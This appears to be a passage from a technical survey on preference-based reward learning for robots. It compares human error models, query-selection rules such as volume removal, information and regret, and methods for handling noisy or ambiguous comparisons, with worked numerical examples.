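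The table shows the expected information, in bits, from a question that separates the true weight vector from the hurried one, (0.8, 0.6). The two vectors rank the options in pair D differently, with gaps of −0.2 and 0.2. The outer columns show the same pair scaled to a tenth and to five times its size, which leaves the boundary unchanged.

| Error model | (0.1, −0.1) | Pair D: (1, −1) | (5, −5) |
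|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed accuracy, $p = 0.85$ | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Logistic, $\beta = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Gap divided by distance, $\beta = 5$ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Similarity noise, halved | 0 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

If answers are certain or the error rate is fixed, a pair's usefulness depends only on how its boundary divides the candidates. A learner that assumes logistic or similarity noise should also make the differences between the two routes as large as possible. If accuracy depends on the utility gap divided by the feature distance, larger differences don't help, because the distance grows along with the gap.

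This doesn't mean that a logistic learner should avoid every near-tie. Suppose it has almost found the true weights and wants to refine the angle. The information an answer gives about a small change in the angle is proportional to

$$P(1-P)\,t^2$$

where $P$ is the person's accuracy on the pair and $t$ is the length of the trade-off part of the feature difference. Pairs B and C both have an accuracy of 0.60, but $t$ is 0.44 for B and 2.44 for C. Pair C is therefore about 31 times as informative. Pair A, the easiest of the four, is over a thousand times less informative than B, because everyone with a similar weight vector would give the same answer.

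The pairs to avoid are close under every plausible weight vector, like B. A pair that is close only because two large differences cancel, like C, is still worth asking about, at least under the logistic model. If accuracy depends on the gap divided by the distance, people find C harder than B, and C is only about 1.2 times as informative.

### Removing volume

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions for their simulated car by a rule called volume removal. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every candidate by the probability that a person with those weights would give that answer. This lowers the total, and the amount lost is the volume removed. If $\bar P$ is the probability of the first option averaged over the candidates, the expected loss is

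$$1 - \bar P^2 - (1-\bar P)^2 = 2\bar P(1-\bar P)$$

The loss is largest when $\bar P$ is one half, so the rule selects the question whose answer the learner can least predict. It leaves out the second term in the information formula, which is the person's own uncertainty.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that the rule gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical options. Every candidate predicts an even split, so either answer halves every candidate's probability. This removes half the volume but leaves the candidates' relative probabilities unchanged.

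Near-identical options cause the same problem. One of their examples is a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal might make it ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. That question splits the range in half, but nobody could see the difference between the two speeds. Bıyık and colleagues think volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck at some other pair before it finds two identical options.

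Volume removal makes more sense under the simpler error models. The second term in the information formula is zero if the person never errs, and the same for every pair if accuracy is fixed. In both cases, volume removal and expected information rank the pairs in the same order, and 4.9 against 5.1 is an excellent question. Volume removal fails when errors depend on the value gap, as Sadigh and colleagues assumed.

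### Questions the person can answer

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with the expected information, also called mutual information, calculated over all the candidates, so a pair of identical options scores zero. The idea is much older than its use in robotics. *Entropy Pursuit for Active Preference Learning* (2017) traces the goal of maximally reducing entropy to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* applies the same rule with normal instead of logistic errors.

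The rule is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues show that if the learner picks from a finite set of pairs and calculates the information exactly, a greedy sequence about three times as long as the best possible sequence gives at least 95% as much information.

The information rule learned the weights faster than the other rule in all four simulated tasks, each run with 100 random weight vectors. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on its questions, especially the early ones. These users followed the same logistic curve that the learner assumed, so the simulations show how well the rule works when the error model is right.

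The evidence from people doesn't depend on that assumption. Fifteen participants did simulated driving and tossing tasks, and twelve worked with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each rule, mixed together, without knowing which rule had produced which. They rated the information rule's questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions. Participants had ranked the features first, a step meant to encourage consistent answers, so an ordinary owner might be less consistent.

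The learner can also use the information calculation to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information and end the session when no question's information exceeds its penalty. If the penalty for asking the owner a question is 0.1 bits, a logistic learner that has only questions with gaps of 0.08 and −0.08 left should stop. A fixed-accuracy learner would calculate 0.39 bits for the same questions and continue.

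### Removing routes instead of weights

Both rules are designed to find the weights, but the robot only needs to find the best route. In 2019, Wilde and colleagues proposed a learner that keeps a probability for each equivalence region, a set of weights that share the same best route. Its query rule computes the same sum as volume removal, but over regions. They argue that regions vary hugely in size, so a question can remove a lot of volume while barely changing which route looks best.

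The experiments tested both rules on simulated users of a factory robot, with 30 questions per trial. The first experiment had 180 trials. A trial counted as converged if the probability of the correct region passed one half.

| Simulated user | Trials converged, region removal | Trials converged, volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Value-gap errors, right about 90% of the time | 70% | 40% |
| Fixed accuracy, $p = 0.9$ | 80% | under 45% |
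| Fixed accuracy, $p = 0.8$ | 42% | 20% |

The 80% is the share of trials that reached a probability of 0.6, a slightly stricter test. The paper describes the results at $p = 0.9$ as lower than those for value-gap users, but the figures it reports are higher. With value-gap users, the median probability of the correct region passed one half at question 17 under region removal, but stayed below 0.2 for all 30 questions under volume removal.

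Each experiment tested both rules on the same kind of user, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Region removal did much better with both kinds of error, so its advantage doesn't depend on the fixed-accuracy model being right.

But the rule has a milder version of the flaw in volume removal. When a boundary cuts through a region, the learner gives either answer a likelihood of one half there, and the rule counts the lost half as progress. Take the fast, middle and wide routes, with equal probabilities and $p = 0.85$. The expected removal is 0.50 for comparing fast with wide and 0.47 for comparing either of them with the middle route, so the rule selects fast against wide. But that question gives only 0.26 bits of information, while the others give 0.35, because it reveals nothing about the middle route's region. The flaw can't become as bad as asking about identical options, because each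 route shown is the best one somewhere, so the answer always shifts the odds between at least two regions.

### Asking where a mistake would be costly

The maximum-regret rule, which Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020, also takes into account how much worse one route is than another. It considers pairs of routes $A$ and $B$ that are each best for some candidate, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and asks about the pair with the highest score:

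$$P(w_A)\,P(w_B)\,\big[\,r(A, w_B) + r(B, w_A)\,\big]$$

Here $r(A, w_B)$ is the regret of taking route $A$ if the person's weights are really $w_B$. For costs, it is the cost of $A$ divided by the cost of the best route. For rewards, it is the share of the best possible reward that the person loses.

Suppose the robot is choosing among four equally likely vectors: the true, hurried and cautious ones, and (0.96, 0.28), which describes someone who cares mostly about time. The fast route is best for this fourth person and worth 1.92 to them, while the wide route is worth 0.56, a loss of 71%. For the cautious person, the figures are reversed. Fast against wide therefore has the highest score, and the robot asks about it first. The true and hurried vectors have the same best route, the middle one, so confusing them loses no value and the robot never asks a question just to tell them apart.

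The rule has no term for how easy a question is, but a pair with high regret also has a large value gap under the two candidates that produced it. The gap between fast and wide is 1.36 for both the cautious person and the one who cares mostly about time, so either would almost always answer correctly. The gap is smaller for people in between, such as the robot's actual owner, who would still answer correctly 88% of the time under the logistic model.

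Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with the information rule on three simulated tasks, with 10 questions per run and 200 runs. The users' errors depended on the value gap, but the regret learner assumed a fixed accuracy of 0.85. The table shows the users' average probability of answering correctly.

| Task | Regret rule | Information rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 0.94 | 0.84 |
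| Driving, with additional features | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each learner's error was how much worse its final path was for the user than the best path. In the simple driving task, the two learners did about equally well, although the information learner came closer to the true weights. In the harder driving task, the regret learner's median error was near zero by the eighth question, while the information learner's was still about 5% at the tenth. With the mobile robot, the regret learner found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. The information learner's average error was still about 15% after eight.

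The result for the mobile robot can't be due to easier questions, because users were right 99% of the time under both rules. The regret rule probably did better there because it focused on the paths. Many of the 19 weights make no difference to where the robot goes, and both learners estimated the weights poorly.

### What the 2020 comparison leaves open

Wilde and colleagues take the regret learner's strong results as support for the fixed-accuracy model, but that learner differed from the one it was compared with in both its error model and its query rule. They didn't test a logistic learner with the regret questions or a fixed-accuracy learner with the information questions, either of which would have helped separate the two effects.

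In the driving tasks, the learners also chose from different pairs. The information rule had 500,000 pairs of random paths, and the regret rule had 40,000 pairs of paths that were each best for some weights. This difference matters less, because Wilde and colleagues report that using the second kind of path with the information rule didn't change its results.

Under the regret rule, users answer 94 to 99% of the questions correctly, so there are few mistakes for the learner to interpret, and the result depends little on how it does so. The result therefore supports using a fixed accuracy with questions that people find easy. It is much weaker evidence for using a fixed accuracy when the learner asks about near-ties, as it would if it chose questions by volume removal or its own information formula.

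The paper also has a sign slip in the formula for its simulated users. It gives the probability of choosing path $P$ over path $Q$ as

$$\frac{e^{c(P)}}{e^{c(P)}+e^{c(Q)}}$$

where $c$ is a path's cost, so users would usually choose the worse path. The formula is right for the two driving tasks, where $c$ is really a reward, but the mobile robot task uses costs and needs a minus sign. This is probably only a slip in the notation, since the users in that task were right 99% of the time.

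### Letting the person say "about equal"

Instead of avoiding near-ties, a learner can let the person say that the options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add this answer to the logistic model with a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference the person can perceive. With $\beta$ written out and $g$ as the value gap,

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-\beta g}}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+\beta g}}$$

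and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". Setting $\delta = 0$ gives back the ordinary logistic curve.

With $\beta = 5$ and $\delta = 1$, the owner answers pair B or C correctly 35% of the time, wrongly 20% and "about equal" 45%. Without the "about equal" option, the owner would be wrong 40% of the time. On pair A, the owner almost never says "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues found that including this option reduced wrong answers in all their simulations.

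The new answer is also informative because it suggests that the true weights lie close to the question's boundary. For example, the gap on pair C is 0.08 under the true vector and −0.78 under the cautious one. If the owner has to choose, the answer gives 0.34 bits. With the third option it gives 0.49 bits, since a cautious person would hardly ever call that pair equal. The option barely helps when both candidate vectors predict a near-tie. With gaps of 0.08 and −0.08, the information rises only from 0.028 to 0.032 bits.

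Volume removal remains a poor rule even with this option. Bıyık and colleagues point out that identical options no longer get the highest possible score. But with $\delta = 1$, identical options still score 0.64, while a question for which half the candidates firmly predict one answer and half firmly predict the other scores only 0.50.

An answer of "about equal" has no obvious interpretation under the fixed-accuracy model, because the model doesn't connect hesitation with the value gap. A learner using this model has to either discard the answer or add a threshold, which brings back the problem of units.

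### Learning which pairs people can judge

Recent systems learn from experience to predict which pairs will get a usable answer, instead of deriving this from an assumed curve. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) teaches a four-legged robot to walk the way a person wants. The person can say that neither of two motions is clearly better, and a second network learns from those answers to predict which pairs the person can judge. The learner asks about such pairs more often. *DAPPER* also trains the robot on a mixture of two rewards, one for what the person seems to prefer (weight 0.4) and one for moving in ways that are easy to tell apart from earlier attempts (weight 0.6).

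Kadokawa and colleagues contrast this with uncertainty sampling, which picks pairs where the predicted probability is close to one half. Uncertainty sampling would do especially badly under the uncertainty-aware noise that Li and colleagues simulate, because the wrong answers fall on the pairs it picks. *DAPPER* needed fewer questions than earlier methods in simulation. However, pair A shows that ease alone is a poor guide to which pairs to ask about.

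*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs that are both informative and likely to get an answer. Its answers come from a vision-language model, a program that reads both images and text, which often declines to choose between similar clips of a robot arm. *SPEAR* therefore multiplies each pair's expected information by the predicted probability of getting an answer. This product is exactly the right quantity if a refusal reveals nothing about the reward. A refusal often reveals that the two clips are about equally good, but *SPEAR* leaves refusals out when it trains the reward model.

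The robot arm succeeded in about 88% of attempts across six simulated tasks, compared with 65% for the best earlier method. Only part of that gain comes from choosing better pairs, because Wu and colleagues also gave the robot a rough reward to guide its early exploration. The results also may not carry over to human answers, since a person may be uncertain about different pairs than a vision-language model is.

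*CLARIFY* (2025) uses ambiguous answers to learn a measure of distance between clips. It moves two clips apart if people clearly prefer one of them and closer together if they can't decide. Unlike an ordinary feature distance, this measure doesn't depend on the engineer's choice of units. However, the robot's owner might hesitate over both pairs B and C, and a learner that drops every such pair would lose C along with B.

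## What happens when the learner assumes the wrong error model

A learner that assumes the wrong error model sometimes just needs more answers to find the right weights. In other cases, it settles on the wrong weights and becomes more confident in them with each further answer.

Suppose a learner assumes logistic errors and asks the robot's owner about pairs A and D until it has measured exactly how often the owner gets each one right. It converts the two rates into log-odds and solves for the weights. The table shows the result for four owners with the same true weights, at 53 degrees, who err in different ways.

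| How the owner errs | Correct on A | Correct on D | Angle the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, $\beta = 5$ | 99.9% | 73% | 53° |
| Same curve, but answers at random 2% of the time | 98.9% | 73% | 57° |
| Same curve, but overlooks distance from people 30% of the time | 98.5% | 53% | 46° |
| Fixed accuracy of 85% | 85% | 85% | 90° |

The second owner's lapses are rare, but they raise the error rate on pair A from 0.1% to 1.1%. From this, the learner infers a value gap for A that is about a third smaller than the true one. The lapses barely affect pair D, so the two estimated gaps are out of proportion and the angle rises to 57 degrees. That is just past the 56 degrees at which the robot switches from the middle route to the wide one.

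In the last row, the learner sees equal accuracy on both pairs and infers that the gaps are equal. The gaps are $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_2 - w_1$, which are equal only if $w_1$ is zero, so the learner concludes that the owner doesn't care about time.

These errors depend heavily on which pairs the learner asks about. If the feature differences were spread evenly in every direction, each pair would have a mirror image with the same value gap and the opposite trade-off. An owner whose accuracy depends only on the gap would err equally often on both, so the pulls toward overweighting time and overweighting distance would cancel. The logistic learner would get the length of the weight vector wrong but its direction right, even for the owner with a fixed accuracy of 85%. Varied pairs therefore help protect against a wrong curve. They don't help with the owner who overlooks distance, because that owner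 errs more on one mirror image than on the other.

### Near-ties and overlooked features

The reverse mismatch is milder. If the learner assumes a fixed accuracy of 0.85 but the owner's errors follow the logistic curve, the learner gives too much weight to answers about near-ties. In 20 answers to pair B, the owner gives more wrong answers than right ones about 13% of the time. After eleven wrong answers and nine right ones, the learner calculates odds of 32 to 1 in favor of the wrong side of the boundary. A logistic learner choosing between gaps of 0.08 and −0.08 would calculate odds of only 2.2 to 1.

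The fixed-accuracy learner also treats answers about easy pairs as less reliable than they are. But this owner is right more often than wrong on every pair, so in the long run the true weights still disagree with the fewest answers. The learner needs more questions to find them, though Wilde and colleagues' 2020 simulations of this mismatch suggest that the increase can be small if the questions are easy.

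Both learners are misled when the owner sometimes overlooks a feature. Suppose the owner overlooks distance from people in 30% of answers and follows the logistic curve in the rest. A fixed-accuracy learner asks about pairs with difference $(1, -r)$ and looks for the value of $r$ at which the majority switches. The true switching point is 0.75. At that point, the answers that account for distance split evenly, but nearly all the others favor the faster route, so the majority wrongly favors it too. The majority switches at 0.95 instead, which gives an angle of 46 degrees, the same as the logistic learner's.

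Making the differences ten times larger helps the fixed-accuracy learner. Attentive answers are then almost always right, and since they make up 70% of the total, the majority answer is right on all but the closest pairs. The angle rises to 52 degrees. The same change doesn't help a logistic learner that asks about A and D, because that learner uses the size of the majority as well as its direction.

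The error at 46 degrees is harmless here because the middle route is still the best. The fixed-accuracy learner would send the robot down the fast route only if the owner overlooked distance in more than about half of all answers. The owner would then lose 0.5 in utility, out of a possible 1.7.

### Too much confidence in the person

A learner can also have the right curve and the wrong $\beta$. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this on simulated people guiding a robot around small grids of colored squares. The robot had only five pieces of feedback from which to learn how much the person valued each color. One learner always assumed $\beta = 1$. Another first estimated $\beta$ from 20 practice answers that the simulated person gave under a reward the robot already knew.

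The learner that assumed $\beta = 1$ did much worse than the one that estimated $\beta$ when the person was very error-prone. The loss was smaller when the person was more reliable than the learner assumed. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that an engineer who can't estimate $\beta$ well should choose a value that is too low rather than too high.

Pair D shows why. With a gap of 0.2, the probability of each answer under the true weights is as follows.

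| Assumed $\beta$ | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

Raising the assumed value from 5 to 20 makes a right answer 1.3 times as probable under the true weights and a wrong answer one-fifteenth as probable. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a right answer can add only a little support for the true weights, while a wrong answer can remove almost all of it. Lowering the assumed value to 1 makes both answers nearly uninformative, so the main effect is slower learning. In the test of a misjudged $p$, errors in either direction did little damage, but the assumed error rate was off by only 0.1.

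Even when the person never errs, a wrong reward can look more likely to the learner than the true one. Ghosal and colleagues, arguing for underestimating $\beta$, claim to prove that this cannot happen, whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. But with $\beta = 5$, a correct answer to pair D has probability 0.73 under the true weights and 0.97 under the cautious ones, which imply a larger gap between the options, so the answer slightly favors the cautious weights. The advice to underestimate $\beta$ still holds, because a correct answer always has a probability of at least one half under the true weights, so no rival can gain more than a factor of 2 from it.

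The estimated $\beta$ also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases, such as caring too much about immediate rewards. A low $\beta$ keeps the learner from giving biased answers too much weight, although it can't describe the bias itself.

### Simulated teachers

Most tests of robot learners use simulated people, because real people are slow and nobody knows their true weights. In 2021, Kimin Lee and colleagues released B-Pref, a set of simulated teachers. Each is a script that prefers the clip with the higher total reward, modified to imitate a human failing. One teacher gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability. Another is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip. A third calls two clips equal if their total rewards are close. Others choose according to a logistic curve, or skip pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behavior.

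In the 2026 paper *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Li and colleagues used B-Pref's teachers as the starting point for their own noise functions. They object that methods for handling wrong answers have mostly been tested on the fixed-rate teacher, whose mistakes are the easiest to spot.

One such method is RIME, which Jie Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. For each answer, it calculates how surprising the answer is under the current reward model:

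$$-\ln P(\text{answer})$$

RIME trains on answers with low surprise and reverses some of those with high surprise. With the true weights and $\beta = 5$, a wrong answer to pair A has a surprise of 7.0 and a right one 0.001, so almost any threshold separates them. On pair B, a wrong answer has a surprise of 0.9 and a right one 0.5, so a threshold low enough to catch the wrong answers would leave hardly any margin above the right ones. It would also remove many correct answers to other close pairs.

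### Flipped answers in simulated control tasks

Li and colleagues ran RIME on three simulated bodies that had to learn to move: Walker (two legs), HalfCheetah and Quadruped. They flipped 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the simulated teacher's answers. The learner had 1,000 comparisons for Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped. The table gives the average final score over five runs for uniform errors, errors on the clips with the most similar motions, and errors on the clips with the closest predicted rewards. A perfect score is about 1,000.

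| Task and share of flipped answers | Uniform | Similar motions | Close predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 |
| Walker, 40% | 120 | 360 | 113 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 |
| HalfCheetah, 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 | 443 | 460 |
| Quadruped, 40% | 102 | 89 | 120 |

When 40% of the answers were wrong in Walker, errors on similar motions harmed learning much less than uniform errors did. In HalfCheetah, the same share of errors prevented learning entirely when they fell on clips with close predicted rewards. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm the errors do.

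The difference in Walker may be partly luck. The standard deviations were 104 for uniform errors and 166 for errors on similar motions, with only five runs of each. Li and colleagues make 96 comparisons with uniform errors (eight kinds of noise on three bodies at four noise levels), and about three differences this large would appear by chance. The collapse in HalfCheetah is much clearer, because those runs had a standard deviation of only 5.

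But the collapse may be due more to RIME than to the errors. Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods that don't filter answers. The next table compares all four methods at 40%. Its last column is for errors on clips that were both similar in motion and close in predicted reward.

| Method | Walker, uniform | Walker, similar | HalfCheetah, uniform | HalfCheetah, close | HalfCheetah, both |
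|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 120 | 360 | 309 | 2 | 0 |
| PEBBLE | 127 | 94 | 234 | 188 | 280 |
| RUNE | 64 | 248 | 296 | 211 | 240 |
| SURF | 46 | 58 | 71 | 171 | 73 |

Only RIME collapsed when the errors fell on close clips. Compared with uniform errors, they lowered PEBBLE's score by 46 points and raised SURF's. RIME cannot detect wrong answers on close pairs, so it trains on them. Once these answers have distorted the reward model, RIME probably begins to reverse correct answers that contradict the model's predictions. A filter designed for one kind of error can therefore perform worse than no filter when the errors are of another kind.

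The advantage in Walker is also inconsistent. Errors on similar motions did less damage than uniform errors under RIME and RUNE, slightly more under PEBBLE, and about the same under SURF.

Li and colleagues stress that RIME usually wasn't the best of the four methods. It came first in 6% of HalfCheetah cases, 37% of Walker cases and 44% of Quadruped cases. A method no better than the other three would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped and worse on HalfCheetah. Filtering seems to help on some tasks and hurt on others.

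The threshold rule for choosing which answers to flip also makes the results hard to apply to people. When 40% of answers are flipped, the teacher is wrong every time on the closest 40% of pairs, while a person who guessed on those pairs would be wrong on about half of them, or 20% of all pairs. The person's guesses would also partly cancel out, whereas the reversed answers always favor the worse option. For errors that combined closeness with large joint torques, Li and colleagues tried several mixtures and picked one for each task and noise level, which probably makes this kind of noise look more harmful.

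### When wrong answers are cheap

Li and colleagues suggest that errors on similar motions do less damage because similar motions earn similar rewards, so the wrong preference misleads the reward model only slightly. For a weighted sum, the logistic model makes this exact. Each answer pulls the weights along the feature difference, by an amount proportional to

$$\beta\,(1-P)\,\lVert d \rVert$$

where $P$ is the probability that the learner gave to the recorded answer. For a wrong answer to pair B or C, $P$ is 0.40 under the true weights. The feature distance is 0.45 for B and 2.44 for C, so the wrong answer to C pulls the weights more than five times as far, even though the value gaps are the same.

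Wrong answers therefore do little harm when the options have similar features, but they may do more when the options are only close in value. Errors on similar motions occur on pairs like B, while errors on clips with close predicted rewards can also occur on pairs like C. This fits the difference between the two HalfCheetah columns.

The harm from errors on similar clips also depends on how similarity is measured. Clips with similar neural-network summaries can still differ a lot in reward, and errors on them were often more harmful than errors on clips with similar raw numbers. In HalfCheetah at a 40% error rate, the scores were 212 and 270, respectively.

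Even errors on pairs like B can become harmful later in training. Once a robot walks fairly well, most of its attempts look alike, and it can improve only by learning which are slightly better. If the answers on those pairs are always wrong, the reward model will train the robot toward the worse attempts, whereas random guesses would just stop it from improving.

Chatbot training offers some related evidence. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained chatbots on comparisons of two preferences, with a label for which was stronger. For example, the label might record that the first reply in one pair is much better than the second, while the replies in another pair are nearly equal. The weaker preference then sets a minimum difference, or margin $m$, for the stronger one:

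$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

Chittepu and colleagues built the training data in two ways. The first gave every preference equal weight, and the second included strong preferences more often. A 3-billion-parameter model trained the first way predicted about 8 percentage points more of the test preferences correctly than the nearest standard method. But its gains came from weak preferences, and it did worse on strong ones. The second way favored the quality of the chatbot's replies. They conclude that getting weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones can make a chatbot worse, so a learner that makes more wrong predictions can still be better.

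The labels came from differences between language models' scores, so this experiment doesn't show whether people can reliably say which of two preferences is stronger. A margin also makes a wrong label more harmful. If the reward model scores two replies equally, a margin of 2 increases the size of the label's gradient from 0.50 to 0.88, whether or not the label is right.

### An AI judge that is wrong almost half the time

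Li and colleagues also trained robots with vision-language models as judges. In CartPole, the task with the pole on a cart, the judge must pick the picture in which the pole is more upright. They compared each judge with a simulated one that made the same share of mistakes at random. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Judge | Wrong answers | Score with this judge | Score with random errors |
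|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 billion parameters | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 32 billion | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest judge was right only slightly more often than chance, yet a robot trained on its answers learned to balance the pole fairly well. A robot trained on answers with the same share of random errors failed completely. Most of the judge's mistakes were on pictures that looked alike, so the robot could still learn from its answers on clearly different pictures.

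If the judge's only errors came from guessing on pictures it couldn't tell apart, it must have guessed on more than nine in ten pairs to be wrong 46% of the time. The remaining pairs were apparently enough. The judge may also have been wrong more often than chance on some pairs, in which case it guessed on fewer.

The pattern doesn't hold for the two larger judges. Robots trained on their judgments scored lower than robots trained with random errors, though each larger judge had only one run, so comparisons involving them are weak. The pattern also doesn't hold in a harder task, where a robot arm has to push a football into a goal. The judges were wrong on 30 to 46% of pairs in that task, and no robot learned it with either kind of error. The models are also old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

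An engineer who knows which pairs the mistakes fall on can simply leave those pairs out. Li and colleagues tried this in Walker, with errors on similar motions. When they knew the share of wrong answers, dropping that share of the pairs, starting with the most similar, beat ordinary RIME. When they didn't know it, dropping the most similar half still helped at error rates of 30 and 40%. In the route example, this method would remove B, which carries little information, and keep C.

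### Training that discounts surprising answers

An engineer who doesn't know where the mistakes fall can change the way the learner scores them. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a loss that levels off for surprising answers:

$$L = 1 - y\,\tanh(\alpha\,\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the predicted reward of the first option minus that of the second, $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first and −1 if they chose the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss changes near a tie. The loss ranges from 0 for a confident, correct prediction to 2 for a confident, wrong one, whereas the logistic loss has no upper limit.

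The two possible answers to a question have losses that add up to 2. If the correct answer has loss $L$ and the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)\,L + \eta\,(2-L) = 2\eta + (1-2\eta)\,L$$

If the error rate is the same for every pair, the mistakes only shrink $L$ by a fixed factor and add a constant, so the best reward stays the same. If the error rate varies between pairs, some pairs count more than others, but a reward that predicts every correct answer with zero loss is still the best, provided that $\eta$ is below one half for every pair. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for the limit in which $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

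In that limit, the loss is 0 for an agreement and 2 for a disagreement, so the learner just counts disagreements, as the fixed-accuracy learner does. The theorem therefore gives another justification for the counting rule. Like the earlier justification, it fails if the person is usually wrong on some pairs, for example because they ignore a feature, or if no reward the learner can represent fits all the correct answers. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, which used $\alpha = 1$ because a step function has no slope for a program to follow.

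With $\alpha = 1$, the loss still limits much of the damage from slips. Suppose the learner's predicted difference on pair A is 7 and the owner presses the wrong button. The slope of the logistic loss is then 0.999 of its maximum, while the slope of the new loss is about 0.000003. But the learner ignores correct answers just as readily when its prediction is confidently wrong, so a bad start can be hard to recover from.

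Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with five items whose single feature runs from 0 to 4. The training data are four correct comparisons between neighbors and one wrong comparison that puts 2 above 4. Under the logistic loss, the wrong answer holds the learned weight down to about 0.5. Under the new loss, the weight reaches 2.3. But any positive weight ranks the five items correctly, so both losses produce the right ranking. The logistic loss only gives lower confidence in it, which seems reasonable when one answer in five is wrong.

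The size of a weight matters when the rest of the reward is fixed. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues learned only the weight on progress along the track, from 1,429 comparisons that ranked drives by lap time. Drivers trained with the logistic loss's weight of 0.5 averaged 278 seconds a lap, compared with 271 seconds for the new loss's weight of 7.0. A program labeled the pairs from the lap times, so the labels contained no human errors. The learner still couldn't fit some answers, presumably because a single feature leaves out something that affects lap time.

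Evidence from human judgements is weaker. In a spacecraft-landing game for which one of the researchers made 148 comparisons, the new loss led to landings on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the logistic loss. This difference was not statistically significant over ten runs with each loss, and neither were the differences in two other tasks with human ratings.

Sun and colleagues also tested how well their classifiers, which score each reply separately, perform when some answers are wrong. They used an existing reward model as the annotator and added logistic errors, with values of $\beta$ that made between 5% and 38% of the 40,000 answers wrong. The Bradley–Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the answers were wrong, but the classifiers did better at higher error rates.

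The Bradley–Terry model lost even though the simulated errors followed exactly the curve it assumes, so a wrong curve can't explain the result. The cause may be how a neural network overfits noisy comparisons. Sun and colleagues also offer a guarantee that a model which agrees with the annotators will rank replies correctly, but it requires agreement on more than 85% of answers. If annotators are wrong 30% of the time, no model can agree with more than about 70% of their new answers, so the guarantee doesn't cover the noisy cases in which the classifiers did best.

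Muslimani and colleagues add that a classifier doesn't account for which alternative each option was compared with. A mediocre reply that happened to be paired with terrible ones counts as a winner. This matters less when the learner sees many random pairings than when a robot asks 20 carefully chosen questions.

### Checks on real answers

An engineer can test several of these assumptions with the answers the learner already collects and a few extra questions. The simplest test repeats some pairs after a delay, with left and right swapped. Suppose the owner answers 30 near-ties like B and 30 easy pairs like A twice each. With a fixed accuracy of 85%, about 8 answers should change in each group. With logistic errors and $\beta = 5$, about 14 should change among the near-ties and probably none among the easy pairs. Swapping the sides also shows whether the owner always picks the left option.

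Another check is to plot the share of answers that agree with the model's prediction against the fitted value gap. A flat line suggests a fixed error rate, and a line that climbs toward 100% suggests value-gap errors. If the line climbs but levels off below 100%, the learner should allow for lapses. The engineer should fit the weights on one set of answers and plot another, because the fitted weights partly reflect mistakes in the answers used to fit them. Errors in the weights also make the fitted gaps less accurate, which flattens the line, so a plot from a few dozen answers can make value-gap errors look more constant than they are.

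It helps to plot accuracy against value gap separately for pairs with small and large feature distances. If people are more accurate on similar pairs than on dissimilar ones at the same value gap, the learner should divide the value gap by the feature distance. If they are less accurate on similar pairs, they may be confusing options that look alike.

A logistic learner is most vulnerable to errors on easy pairs, so these pairs should be checked separately. Pairs like A, in which one option is better on every feature, work well because the right answer doesn't depend on the exact weights. But it takes many of them to show that slips are rare. After 20 easy pairs without a mistake, an error rate as high as 14% is still plausible at the 95% level. After 60, the limit is about 5%. If the learner can't ask that many questions, its model should include a small lapse rate anyway.

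Asking about pairs that differ in only one feature might reveal an ignored feature, but repeating questions won't. An owner who never looks at distance from people has no reason to prefer either route when the difference is (0, 1), and will guess or call the routes equal. The test can fail because such a pair may draw attention to a feature the owner overlooks in ordinary pairs.

The engineer can also ask for practice answers under a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did, for instance by telling the owner to pretend that only time matters. The engineer then knows the true value gaps and can count mistakes directly. However, people may be more or less careful with assigned preferences than with their own.

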